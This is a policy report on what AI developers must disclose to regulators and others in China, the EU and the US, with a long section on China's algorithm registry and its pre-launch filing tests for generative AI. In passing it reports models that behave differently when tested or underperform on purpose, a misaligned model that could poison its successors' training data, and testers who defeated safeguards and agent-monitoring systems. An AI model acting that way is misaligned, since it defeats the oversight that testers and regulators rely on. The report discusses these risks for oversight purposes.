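# What AI developers must disclose in China, the European Union and the United States, and to whom

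## Who receives AI disclosures and what makes one useful for safety oversight

In AI regulation, a disclosure is information about a model, a service or an incident that a developer gives to someone outside the company. Governments began requiring disclosures in the early 2020s, and their requirements differ widely. Companies in China submit documents to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. The European Union collects technical documentation and confidential safety reports through the AI Office, a body within the European Commission. The US Congress has passed no general disclosure law for AI developers. Federal agencies rely mostly on companies' promises, but California and New York have their own laws.

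Rules on labelling AI-made pictures and text are separate from disclosure for safety oversight. Giardini, Fischer and Fritz (2024), in *Two AI Transparency Concerns that Governments Should Align On*, distinguish the worry that people cannot tell when they are dealing with AI from the worry that they cannot see how it works. A label can show a viewer that AI made an image, but not what risks the model poses.

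### Models, services and evaluations

A model is a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model can produce text, images or actions. A service is the product people use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a service that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content-processing software. Developers often add filters when they build the service, to block harmful requests and answers. A company can therefore report truthfully that its chatbot refuses to discuss nerve agents, while the underlying model may answer the same question in another company's product that lacks the filter.

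An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scores. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and look for ways around the safeguards. Companies and governments rely partly on evaluation results when they decide about releases, but the results are less reliable than a percentage suggests. Bengio and colleagues describe models that use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions, behave differently when they recognise a test, or underperform on it. A red team that finds nothing may have had too little time or access. Anyone who receives a score needs to know who ran the test, what tools they used, and how hard they tried to make the model misbehave.

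The developer already knows most of this, along with what data went into training and what safety problems came up along the way. Outsiders cannot rebuild the model to find out for themselves, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use.

Those internal systems are the hardest to see, because a regulator has no independent way to learn that they exist. Some of them write training code, generate data for later models or run safety tests. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, warn that a misaligned or compromised model doing this work could poison the training data of its successors. ("Frontier" developers build the most capable general models of their time.) *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI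 Regulation* (2026) points out that whether a law covers a system may depend on its computing power, capabilities or use, but a regulator must show that the law applies before it can compel the company to reveal those facts.

### The recipients

The same document is worth more to some recipients than to others, because their powers differ.

| Recipient | What it can do with a disclosure |
|---|---|
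| Regulator | Demand changes, impose fines, or delay or stop a release, where the law gives it those powers |
| Security agency | Test the model with specialist or secret knowledge, warn other agencies, prepare defences |
| Public, including journalists and researchers | Choose another product, criticise the company, press legislators to act |
| Downstream provider (a company that builds another developer's model into its own product) | Add safeguards, limit its own product, change supplier |
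| Outside auditor | Compare the developer's claims with its records and systems |
| Rights holder, such as an author or publisher | Object to the use of a work, negotiate a licence, sue |
| The company's own board | Postpone a release, pay for more safety work, replace executives |

A board is part of the company, but its members depend on what the staff choose to report, much as outsiders do.

Access to confidential material has already led to fixes. Charnock and colleagues describe how a staff member of METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers had access to non-public versions of safeguards from Anthropic and OpenAI and found ways to defeat them. Their findings were used to strengthen the safeguards.

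Ordinary users get less from current practice. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build with it and 56 policymakers. Only 28% of users thought current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. The researchers recruited respondents through an online platform and personal contacts, so the figures do not represent any country's population.

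*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing the information by recipient. Details of training runs, data and computing resources would go only to governments. Test results, incidents, near misses and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to rival developers, provided those rivals report in return. Few companies have promised anything so specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve developers on, among other things, their written commitments to share information about dangerous capabilities and threats with governments and other companies, and seven scored 25% or less.

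### Three purposes

Disclosures serve safety oversight when they help people outside a development team detect a risk of serious harm and get it reduced. They serve state control when they let a government influence what content a service produces, who may offer it or who may obtain the technology. They serve market legitimacy when they help make a company or product acceptable to customers, investors, rights holders or legislators.

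The same description of training data can serve safety oversight, censorship and copyright enforcement. A biosecurity specialist will check it for papers on dangerous viruses, since filtering them out can keep a model from acquiring that knowledge. A censor will look for forbidden political writing, and a publisher for its own books. Because a disclosure's purpose depends on who reads it and what that reader can do next, the title of the law that requires it is a poor guide to its purpose.

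A disclosure made or required for selfish or political reasons can still be useful. A government has ordinary reasons to know who operates a service that reaches millions of people. Companies sometimes support disclosure because they gain from it. In *Full Disclosure*, a study of eighteen disclosure policies in fields from finance to food, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) recount that American food companies backed nutrition labels in 1990 partly to avoid differing state rules and partly to profit from healthier products. They conclude that disclosure rules last longer when at least some of the companies that must comply see a benefit.

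### Five questions to ask of a disclosure

Fung and colleagues consider a disclosure policy successful only if recipients use the information to change what they do, companies notice and respond, and the response reduces the harm that the policy was meant to reduce. Los Angeles County's requirement that restaurants post a hygiene grade in the window, introduced in 1998, met this test. Early research found that restaurants with high grades earned more and those with a C earned less, that kitchens became cleaner, and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. In *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006) argue that the most important condition for a disclosure system to work is that it fits into how both recipients and companies make decisions.

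Diners can avoid a restaurant with a dirty kitchen, but choosing a different chatbot would not protect anyone from an epidemic caused with an AI's help. Fung and colleagues rule out disclosure as the main remedy when society cannot accept leaving some people exposed to a risk. Congress, for example, banned leaded petrol rather than labelling it and letting drivers choose. For the gravest AI risks, the value of disclosure therefore depends largely on whether the recipient can act on everyone's behalf. Kolt and colleagues say more about such recipients. The following questions draw on both works.

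1. **Does the content bear on serious harm?** A long file may hold little that does. Kolt and colleagues ask for evidence of dangerous capabilities, the results of safety tests, and near misses as well as actual injuries, because a database of past harms gives no warning of a new kind. For models in use inside a company, Charnock and colleagues suggest asking how long the models work without human steering, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

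2. **Does it arrive before the decision it should inform?** Los Angeles diners see the grade at the door, while they can still walk away. For a model, the decision may be whether to release it, whether to give it access to internal systems, or whether to go on training it. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether a report should fall due on a fixed date or when a model crosses a danger threshold, and they note that such a threshold may be hard to define. A fixed date is easier to enforce, though a model can change a good deal between two dates. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report benchmark scores for internal models at every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

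3. **Can anyone check it?** When Fung and colleagues wrote, the United States had no systematic audit of the toxic pollution figures that factories reported, so nobody knew how accurate they were. In AI, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as a systematic review, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. It adds that outside assessors, even when they have no conflict of interest, often lack the access they would need to judge risk. Audits can fail too. The energy company Enron had an auditor, and it still hid its losses from investors until it collapsed in 2001.

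4. **Can the recipient act on it?** American employers have had to give workers safety sheets on hazardous chemicals since the 1980s. One study found that workers understood only about 60% of the contents, and those who did understand often found it daunting to change jobs or to persuade a manager to use another chemical. Kolt and colleagues list what a government body needs: security good enough to protect the information, the technical skill to interpret it, the legal authority and resources to respond, and enough independence to do so impartially. An agency can easily have the authority without the skill, or the skill without the authority.

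5. **Does a false or missing statement cost anything?** Fung and colleagues want substantial penalties for misreporting and for silence, with enforcement to match, because organisations nearly always resist revealing the risks they create. The difficulty is that honesty has a price as well. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to hand over test results may lead some developers to test less, and that a candid report can expose a company to lawsuits. They suggest legal protection for those who report in good faith and sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. The aim is to make a lie or an omission cost more than bad news.

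### An invented example

Suppose a developer is two weeks from releasing a model. Its testers ask volunteers with no laboratory training to plan, on paper, how to produce a dangerous virus. Volunteers with only a search engine get stuck, but those who use the model find and correct their mistakes.

The board is the first body that can act on the finding. It can delay the launch, order new safeguards and have the test repeated, but its members may be reluctant to lose the revenue. If only the board is told of the finding, nobody else knows that it has this choice.

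Unlike the board, a security agency with biologists on its staff can judge whether the model adds anything to what textbooks already offer, test other companies' models for the same ability, and warn the firms that sell laboratory materials. But the agency may have no power to stop the launch. A regulator may have that power, but if its staff are experts in consumer law or prohibited speech, they might not read the report until after release. The two offices are far more useful together than either is alone, provided that one passes the finding to the other.

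An outside auditor can check whether the new safeguards work if the developer lets it try to break them. Rival developers need to know what kind of help the model gave and which safeguards held so that they can examine their own systems. They can learn this without seeing how the model was built. A company that uses the model in a homework app needs only a warning that the risk exists and clear instructions on which filters to keep on, while a novelist whose books are in the training data has no use for the finding.

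The value of disclosing to the public depends on how much detail is given. A general statement lets journalists and legislators ask why the launch is going ahead. The volunteers' full transcripts would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop, and even a short notice could show them which model to try. Timing also matters, because if the developer publishes the model for download and reports the finding a month later, no regulator can recall the copies.

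Safety test results are often inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The recipient of such a result has to judge how much doubt is tolerable, so it needs to know the test's method and weaknesses as well as its conclusion.

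### The main instruments

Developers in the three jurisdictions make their disclosures mainly through these laws, agreements and company documents:

- China's rules on recommendation algorithms (in force since March 2022) and on generative AI services (August 2023)
- the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House (July 2023)
- safety frameworks and system cards, in which companies describe their own rules and models (2023 onwards)
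- the testing agreements of Anthropic and OpenAI with the US government (August 2024)
- the EU AI Act (2024), with duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, and its Code of Practice (July 2025)
- California's SB 53 (September 2025) and New York's RAISE Act (December 2025)
- the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026)

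## China's public registry of algorithms

China's registry of algorithms is the oldest of these instruments. At the end of 2021, the CAC and three other government bodies issued rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which video, headline or product a user sees next. The rules took effect on 1 March 2022 and require companies to describe their more influential algorithms to the CAC, which publishes only a short part of each description. In January 2023, a second set of rules extended this requirement to synthetic media, such as AI-made voices and altered faces.

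### Which services must file

*Translation* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) gives the full text of the 2022 rules in English. The rules cover algorithms that generate content, personalise recommendations, rank items, filter search results or make dispatching decisions, such as which driver gets an order. The duty to file applies only to services "with public opinion properties or having social mobilization capabilities", meaning services that can shape what people think and say in public, or move many of them to act together.

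The rules do not define the phrase, so a company that is unsure whether it applies has to judge for itself. Local officials may not help. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, states in its main text that every company using recommendation algorithms to serve users in China must file. A cautious company that followed this advice would file regardless of its influence on opinion.

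The company must file within ten working days of starting the service, so a recommendation service can run for two weeks before the regulator hears of it. The company must report any later change within ten working days, and if it closes the service, it has twenty working days to cancel the filing. If the documents are complete, the CAC must accept them within thirty working days and issue a filing number, which the company displays in its app or on its website with a link to the public entry.

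The synthetic media rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), took effect on 10 January 2023. They cover "deep synthesis", the use of AI to generate or alter text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*, Article 19 requires filings from synthetic media services that meet the public opinion test and from "technical supporters", the companies that supply their technology. An app developer that buys face-swapping software must file even if its supplier already has, so the CAC can see both who makes a tool and who offers it to the public.

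The authorities first warn a company that fails to file and order it to correct the failure. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, they can suspend updates to its service and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000). If a company obtained its filing by hiding facts or submitting false documents, the authorities revoke the filing and, in serious cases, can impose the same suspension and fine.

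Fines of this size would matter little to Tencent or ByteDance, and much less than losing access to customers. The South China Morning Post reports that failure to register a synthetic media algorithm can lead to removal from Chinese app stores. By 2023 the stores had begun to check AI apps before launch, so in practice a developer may need its filing number earlier than the ten-day deadline suggests.

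### What a filing contains

*Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, a 2023 guide by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, divides the procedure into three steps. First, the company describes itself, uploading a table that identifies the department responsible for algorithm security and sets out its internal policies, including those on monitoring, emergencies and ethical review. CAC staff must approve this part before the company can continue.

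In the second step, the company enters the algorithm's type and technical details, uploads a security self-assessment and proposes a text for publication. In the third step, a service provider lists the products that use the algorithm and says what they do, while a technical supporter describes the support it gives to other companies.

The self-assessment is the most substantial document. According to Zhong Lun, it covers the algorithm's workflow, data and model, its use in the service, the risks and the measures against them. It also covers "intervention strategies", the ways the company can change the results. Providers of synthetic media must also explain how they govern content, mark generated material, debunk rumours and protect users' rights.

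| What the public sees | What only the CAC sees |
|---|---|
| Provider's name | Department responsible for algorithm security, and its internal policies |
| Algorithm's name and type | Name and source of each training data set |
| Short description: basic principle, operating mechanism, use and purpose | Whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal data |
| Filing number | Security self-assessment |

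The company writes its own public description. When Zhong Lun wrote, the CAC had set no detailed requirements for it, and the firm advised readers to follow industry practice and avoid revealing trade secrets. Companies therefore have good reason to write as little as the CAC will accept.

### Carnegie's study of the user manual

Outsiders learned about much of the non-public part from the registry's user manual, which anyone could download from its landing page. The first thirty filings, which the CAC published in August 2022, included algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, but most were a single page with six short answers. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, Sheehan and Du (2022) studied the manual's screenshots of the forms that companies fill in.

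One screenshot showed a page where the company must name every data set used to train the model, whether open-source or built in-house, and give its specific source. The company must also state whether the algorithm's inputs include biometric data or other personal information. The 2022 rules do not spell out either requirement, and the public entries do not include the companies' answers. A second screenshot showed where to upload the self-assessment as a PDF.

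Sheehan and Du concluded that registration did not give the Chinese government direct access to the algorithms or their code, although some observers had assumed it did. The manual described a form with questions and uploaded documents, and further reporting supported their conclusion. Filing therefore requires a company to describe its algorithm. An inspection may go further, because Article 28 of the rules requires companies to give inspectors the necessary "technical, data, etc., support and assistance". The article does not mention source code, so it neither expressly grants access to it nor rules it out.

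The manual gave the titles of two more sections, "Algorithm Strategy" and "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism", but did not show their pages. A blank form also can't show how fully companies answer. Sheehan and Du thought the self-assessment might be anything from cursory to comprehensive. Zhong Lun's later list of its contents makes it more likely that the assessment is meant to be comprehensive, though a company can still write very little under each heading.

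On 9 November 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China replaced the registry described above with a single system for filing algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and blockchain services, according to its announcement, *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). The announcement does not list the fields in the new forms, so some of the details above may have changed.

### What a public entry tells a reader

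Weibo, a Chinese social network, runs a widely read list of trending topics called "hot search". Its registry entry, as Sheehan and Du report it, explains the ranking in one line: the algorithm adds "search popularity, discussion popularity, and dissemination popularity" and multiplies the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient". In other words:

*score = (search + discussion + dissemination) × interaction rate*

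Sheehan and Du remark that someone who knew nothing about this algorithm could practically have guessed this. The formula does not show how Weibo measures any of the four quantities or over what period. It also has no term for human intervention, so readers cannot use it to learn why a topic vanished from the list. Yet Article 11 of the rules requires services to set up manual intervention, and to display information that conforms to "mainstream value orientations" in prominent places such as hot search.

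Entries for synthetic media can be just as plain. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, describes one from the first list, in which a Shenzhen company registered facial image synthesis for an app called Doupai. The app alters the faces in pictures that users upload, which is already clear to anyone who has opened it.

The latest figures for filed algorithms are incomplete. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes synthetic media filings in batches, and the South China Morning Post and Digital Policy Alert give the sizes of five of the first seven: 41 in June 2023, then 266, 394, 492 and 487 between February and August 2024. Companies had therefore filed at least 1,680 synthetic media algorithms by August 2024. The CAC released its nineteenth list on 30 October 2026, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Published Fifth CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm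 Filing List*, so the true total must be higher. It would also include recommendation algorithms, which the CAC lists separately. A better-known figure, 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, is for the separate filing procedure for chatbots and other generative services, and comes from the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

### Opinion control and regulatory knowledge

Much in the rules suggests that the registry is the state's record of which services can influence public opinion. The filing requirement applies to services with that ability. Article 6 requires providers to "vigorously disseminate positive energy", an official phrase for uplifting content, while Article 14 forbids them to manipulate trending lists or sway online opinion for their own purposes. Together, these articles allow companies to direct public attention only in ways the state approves. A filing shows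 the CAC which algorithm directs that attention, how staff can intervene in it and which department is responsible.

The registry also includes censorship tools. Sheehan and Du found registered algorithms for "security risk identification", whose task is to "dispose of illegal information and content". When the first synthetic media list came out, Cai's *China publishes white list of deep fake providers to preserve national security* described it as a measure to protect national security and "core socialist values".

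Other evidence suggests that the CAC also wanted to learn how algorithms work. *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan, 2023) describes the registry as a central database that helps officials find out how companies build and use AI, which is a goal of regulators everywhere. Before the registry, Sheehan and Du write, officials "didn't know what they didn't know". Even a bare outline of an algorithm shows them what information they lack and what to ask for next. The CAC could also reuse the registry when the synthetic media rules arrived, so it did not need to create another procedure.

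Besides addressing public opinion, the rules require companies to protect the pay and rest of workers who take orders from an algorithm, and they forbid unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits. In May 2026 the CAC pledged tighter regulation of discriminatory order allocation, unfair pricing and excessive penalties for delivery workers, according to Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026). The pledge is good evidence of the CAC's wider interest in algorithms, but it does not show that the filings helped officials find the abuses.

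It is unclear how well the officials understand the algorithms. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees resorted to "a mix of metaphors and simplified language" to explain their algorithms to the CAC. But the review seems to be more than a formality, since officials were evidently reading the documents and sending them back. The rules require the CAC to accept a complete filing within thirty working days, but Zhong Lun's lawyers had seen the process take more than two months because of repeated revisions.

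The registry mainly helps users check whether a service has filed and who runs it. The new system lets anyone search by provider, filing name or number, according to IT之家's *网信办：互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线* (2026). Article 17 of the 2022 rules is of more practical help to users. It entitles them to switch off personalised recommendations and delete the tags that a service has attached to them, without having to consult the registry.

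Both readings can be true, because an official who understands an algorithm also knows what to order a company to change. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan observe that some of China's requirements are so vague that they shift power from companies to regulators, who can use them to force almost any change.

The non-public part of a filing could also help regulators oversee safety, for example if a company's self-assessment frankly described how criminals could misuse a synthetic voice. But none of the known fields requires companies to test for dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons. The 2022 rules also cover only services that provide information to users in mainland China, so a company that ran a powerful model only for its own research would not have to file under them.

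### The EU's Digital Services Act

Sheehan and Du considered the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, the most direct parallel to the Chinese registry. The Act also requires greater transparency about recommendation algorithms, but it adds a duty to undergo audits, which China's 2022 rules do not contain. In China, the company assesses its own algorithm, and the CAC inspects it together with the telecommunications, police and market authorities. Article 29 of the Chinese rules requires the inspectors to keep commercial secrets confidential.

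The rules let Chinese users complain to the company or to the authorities, but users cannot read the company's self-assessment, which their complaint might contradict. Sheehan and Du point out that the government decides what counts as a security risk and does not invite citizens to judge whether an algorithm is biased. If a company misled the CAC about its algorithm and officials failed to notice, there would be no outside auditor to catch it.

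## China's filing of generative AI services before launch

Chinese officials review chatbots, image generators and similar services more strictly than recommendation algorithms. They test such a service before the public can use it, and they can send it back. The legal basis is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued on 10 July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, has the text in English under the same title (2023).

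Article 4 of the Measures mixes political rules with consumer protection. Services must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and must not generate content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. The ban also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and harmful false information. The same article requires providers to prevent discrimination and to respect intellectual property, privacy and people's health. Article 9 holds providers responsible, as producers, for the content their services generate.

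The duty to disclose is in Article 17, which requires providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. This scope comes from the 2022 algorithm rules. The article does not mention approval before launch, and the 2022 rules let a company file up to ten working days after it starts the service. Officials run the review before launch as a separate procedure, on the basis of the Measures. The Guangzhou guide calls this review "large model filing" and describes it separately from algorithm filing. A company may have to complete both filings.

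### From the provincial office to the CAC

The company first collects a form from its provincial internet office. It then assesses its own service and submits its documents and test accounts. The provincial office reviews the documents and runs safety tests. If the service falls short, the company must revise the documents or adjust the model and apply again. If the service passes, the office sends the case to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in Beijing, which reviews the documents again and does its own technical review. The company receives a filing number if it passes this stage and otherwise has to start a new filing.

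According to the Guangzhou guide, the file includes:

- a description of the service, the algorithm, the training data and the content moderation
- the safety assessment report
- the annotation rules, which tell the people who label training data how to do it
- the list of blocked keywords and the test questions
- the user agreement and privacy policy
- details of the programming interface (API), through which other software can call the model
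- test accounts with the added moderation switched on, and others with it switched off

The accounts without moderation are the most useful item for anyone concerned with safety, because officials with both kinds of account can ask the filtered service and the underlying model the same question.

The review takes weeks or months. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that the average filing time in the city had fallen to two months and that companies there had filed 216 large models (gmt8press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026).

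Companies must still disclose some information after launch. Article 19 requires them to explain the sources, types and labelling rules of their training data to inspectors on request, and to provide technical and data support. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities. It must also report anyone who uses the service for illegal activities.

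### Filing and registration

Many companies build a product on another developer's model. If that model has already passed the full procedure, the product usually needs only a lighter one, called registration.

| | Full filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|
| Typical case | A public service on the company's own model, or on an open model that nobody has filed | An app or function that directly calls a filed model |
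| Who handles it | Provincial office, then the CAC | Local internet office |
| Safety assessment report | Required | Not required |
| Completed by 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Both lists are growing fast. At the end of 2025 they held 748 filed services and 435 registered applications, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 30 June 2026 they held 988 and 598, according to the latest announcement by the Cyberspace Administration of China, which 第一财经 reported in *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Registrations more than doubled in the ten months to that date, which suggests that much of the growth now comes from companies that use models rather than train them. The totals count only completed cases, so without the number of refusals, nobody outside the government can work out how hard the test is to pass.

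Which of the two procedures applies depends on how much a company changes the model. *企业AI备案了吗？* (朱 and 吕, 2026), a guide by lawyers at the firm Jincheng Tongda, explains that writing prompts, connecting a company's documents or fixing the output format does not normally affect a model's filed status. Substantial retraining may turn it into a new model that needs its own filing. The public rules set no numerical threshold, so the guide advises companies to consider whether the model's weights (the numbers set in training) or abilities have changed and who controls it.

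Through registration, the authorities learn which products use which model. If officials find a fault in a model, they can in principle look up the registered products that depend on it. An app must also show the model's name and its filing or registration number in a prominent place or on its product page, so outsiders can see which developer's model an unfamiliar chatbot uses.

### The 31 risks

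Two successive documents from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out what the safety assessment should test. Companies were to assess themselves against the first, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003, and submit the report when they filed. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded it on 1 November 2025. Its text appears in the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). A research institute of the police ministry helped draft the national standard, as did Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and other companies whose services have to pass the tests.

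Both documents use the same list of 31 risks:

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harming someone's health, defamation, invading privacy |
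| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or counselling |

The list begins with politics, but most of it would be familiar to a regulator in Brussels or California. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published translations of both documents. In its note on the 2024 text, CSET describes risks such as algorithmic bias and personal data leaks as widely recognised abroad, and the guidance on questions about China's political system and history as specific to a tightly censored internet. In its introduction to *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of a related draft standard on training data, CSET notes that "safety" there includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

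The first 29 risks also determine which data a company may use to train a model. Before collecting data from a source such as a website, the company must check a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, the company may not use the source. The company checks again after collecting the data. A foreign news site with many articles critical of the Chinese government could fail this test even if its reporting was accurate.

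### Samples and pass marks

The standard sets these tests:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
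| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

These numbers are the same as in 2024, but their status has changed. TC260-003 had all the sample sizes and pass marks in its main text. The current standard has only the 90% mark for answers and the 5% limit for data sources there, with the sample sizes, the refusal rates and the 96% and 98% marks in an appendix labelled "for reference". The standard itself is also recommended rather than compulsory, as the "T" in "GB/T" indicates. A company that wants its filing number still has good reason to meet the figures, since the standard's stated uses include filing, registration and testing.

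The company draws its questions from banks it builds itself. The main bank must have at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 on each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 on each of the others. The company should update this bank monthly. It should also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly.

The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any further processing. A company therefore cannot get a poor model through the test by adding a filter, and users of the finished service should see fewer unacceptable answers than the test found.

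The last row of the table limits how often a model may refuse questions it should answer. The bank of these questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", and the model may refuse no more than 15 in a sample of 300. A company therefore cannot comply by making its model refuse every question about China. Because the model's answers must also pass the test for acceptable content, the standard pushes developers towards approved answers as well as refusals.

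### What 1,000 answers can show

Suppose a company puts 1,000 questions to its model and reviewers accept 900 of the answers. The model passes, with 100 failures.

A sample of this size works well for detecting frequent faults. A model that gives acceptable answers 88% of the time would reach 900 out of 1,000 only about once in 37 attempts, so a clearly substandard model will seldom pass by luck. If the model tends to insult minorities or reveal telephone numbers, a thousand questions on those subjects will probably show it, and the company can then retrain the model and repeat the test.

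Now suppose the model does far better and gives no unacceptable answer at all. Its true failure rate might still be above zero. If each answer has a chance *p* of failing, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 answers is:

*(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰*

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. With a perfect score, the company can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A service that answered a million similar questions a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. To lower this limit to one in a million, the company would need about three million answers without a failure.

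A content regulator can tolerate a failure rate of 0.3% because most bad answers reach one user and the company can block similar ones afterwards. With instructions for a biological weapon, a single good answer to the wrong person may be enough to cause serious harm. People who want such an answer will also rephrase the question until something works, so a failure rate measured on a fixed bank of questions gives little idea of their chances. Testing for this danger requires skilled red-teaming, or experts who can judge how much the model would help a real project.

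Averaging can also hide failure on a single topic. If a bank of 2,000 questions includes the minimum of 50 on terrorism and extremism, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model could fail all 25 and use only a quarter of the 100 failures it is allowed. The 90% mark alone would not catch such a serious failure, though the separate refusal test probably would.

The 2024 document told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on its possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It included no tests for these risks. The 2025 standard has no such clause. Its catch-all category of "other content prohibited by laws" may cover weapons instructions, and it adds a requirement that companies regularly inspect their models for backdoors, which are hidden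 flaws that an attacker can trigger. But no part of its assessment measures whether a model can plan a cyberattack or would mislead the people testing it. The tests assess only what a model writes in reply to a question, not the actions through which an AI agent can do harm.

### Officials' tests and political refusals

Officials also test services with their own questions. The Financial Times article *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (McMorrow and Hu, 2024) quotes an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou who described a CAC team auditing the firm from its conference room. The company failed the first time. The employee said the reason was not very clear, so the firm asked its peers what to change and passed on the second attempt. The process took months. Other people who knew the procedure told the newspaper that many of the test questions concerned political sensitivities and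 President Xi Jinping. These are anonymous accounts from a few companies, but they fit the sequence of testing, correction and retesting in the Guangzhou guide.

The political restrictions are visible in the models' answers. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked models from China and elsewhere about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often, and their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate. Filing is unlikely to be the only cause, because these models also learn from an internet that is already censored. The advocacy group Human Rights in China argues in its *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) that political requirements are increasingly part of how Chinese AI systems are designed and run.

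### Filing as a licence

The filing procedure gives officials much more power than a simple notification requirement would. They test the service and can demand changes to the model, and the company receives its number only when they are satisfied. The Measures set no deadline for the review, do not require officials to give reasons for a refusal and provide no appeal. For a company waiting to launch, filing is hard to distinguish from a permit. The drafters evidently regarded the two as different, since Article 23 mentions "administrative permits" separately, for cases where other laws require them.

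In April 2026 the central internet authorities began a campaign against abuses of AI. Its first priorities included services that had not filed or registered as required. In the first phase, the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, but that figure covers every kind of violation, so it does not show how many had not filed or registered. 朱 and 吕 describe a company that had connected its product to a filed model and assumed it did not need to file or register itself, until local officials told it to correct this.

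According to the law firm Han Kun, a leading app store operator announced on 31 July 2023 that it was removing nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. It told their developers that they lacked the permits needed to operate in China, referring to the synthetic media rules and a licence from the industry ministry. The Interim Measures did not take effect until two weeks later, so the removals are evidence of app stores' power to block apps rather than of early enforcement of the new filing requirement.

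The filing requirement also shapes a product long before the developer submits it. Sabio warns foreign companies in *What is China's AIGC Filing?* that filing can affect the design of the model, where they host it, how data flows and when they can launch. His firm, AppInChina, has a commercial interest in the subject, but the advice is consistent with the contents of the file, because a developer that expects an official to examine its data sources and blocked keywords will choose both with that official in mind.

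The procedure may be justified even if it amounts to a licence. Governments license medicines and airliners to find dangers before people are harmed. The CAC reviews a service before launch, can question the model without its added filters, and can refuse approval. Few other disclosures give the recipient as much power to prevent harm.

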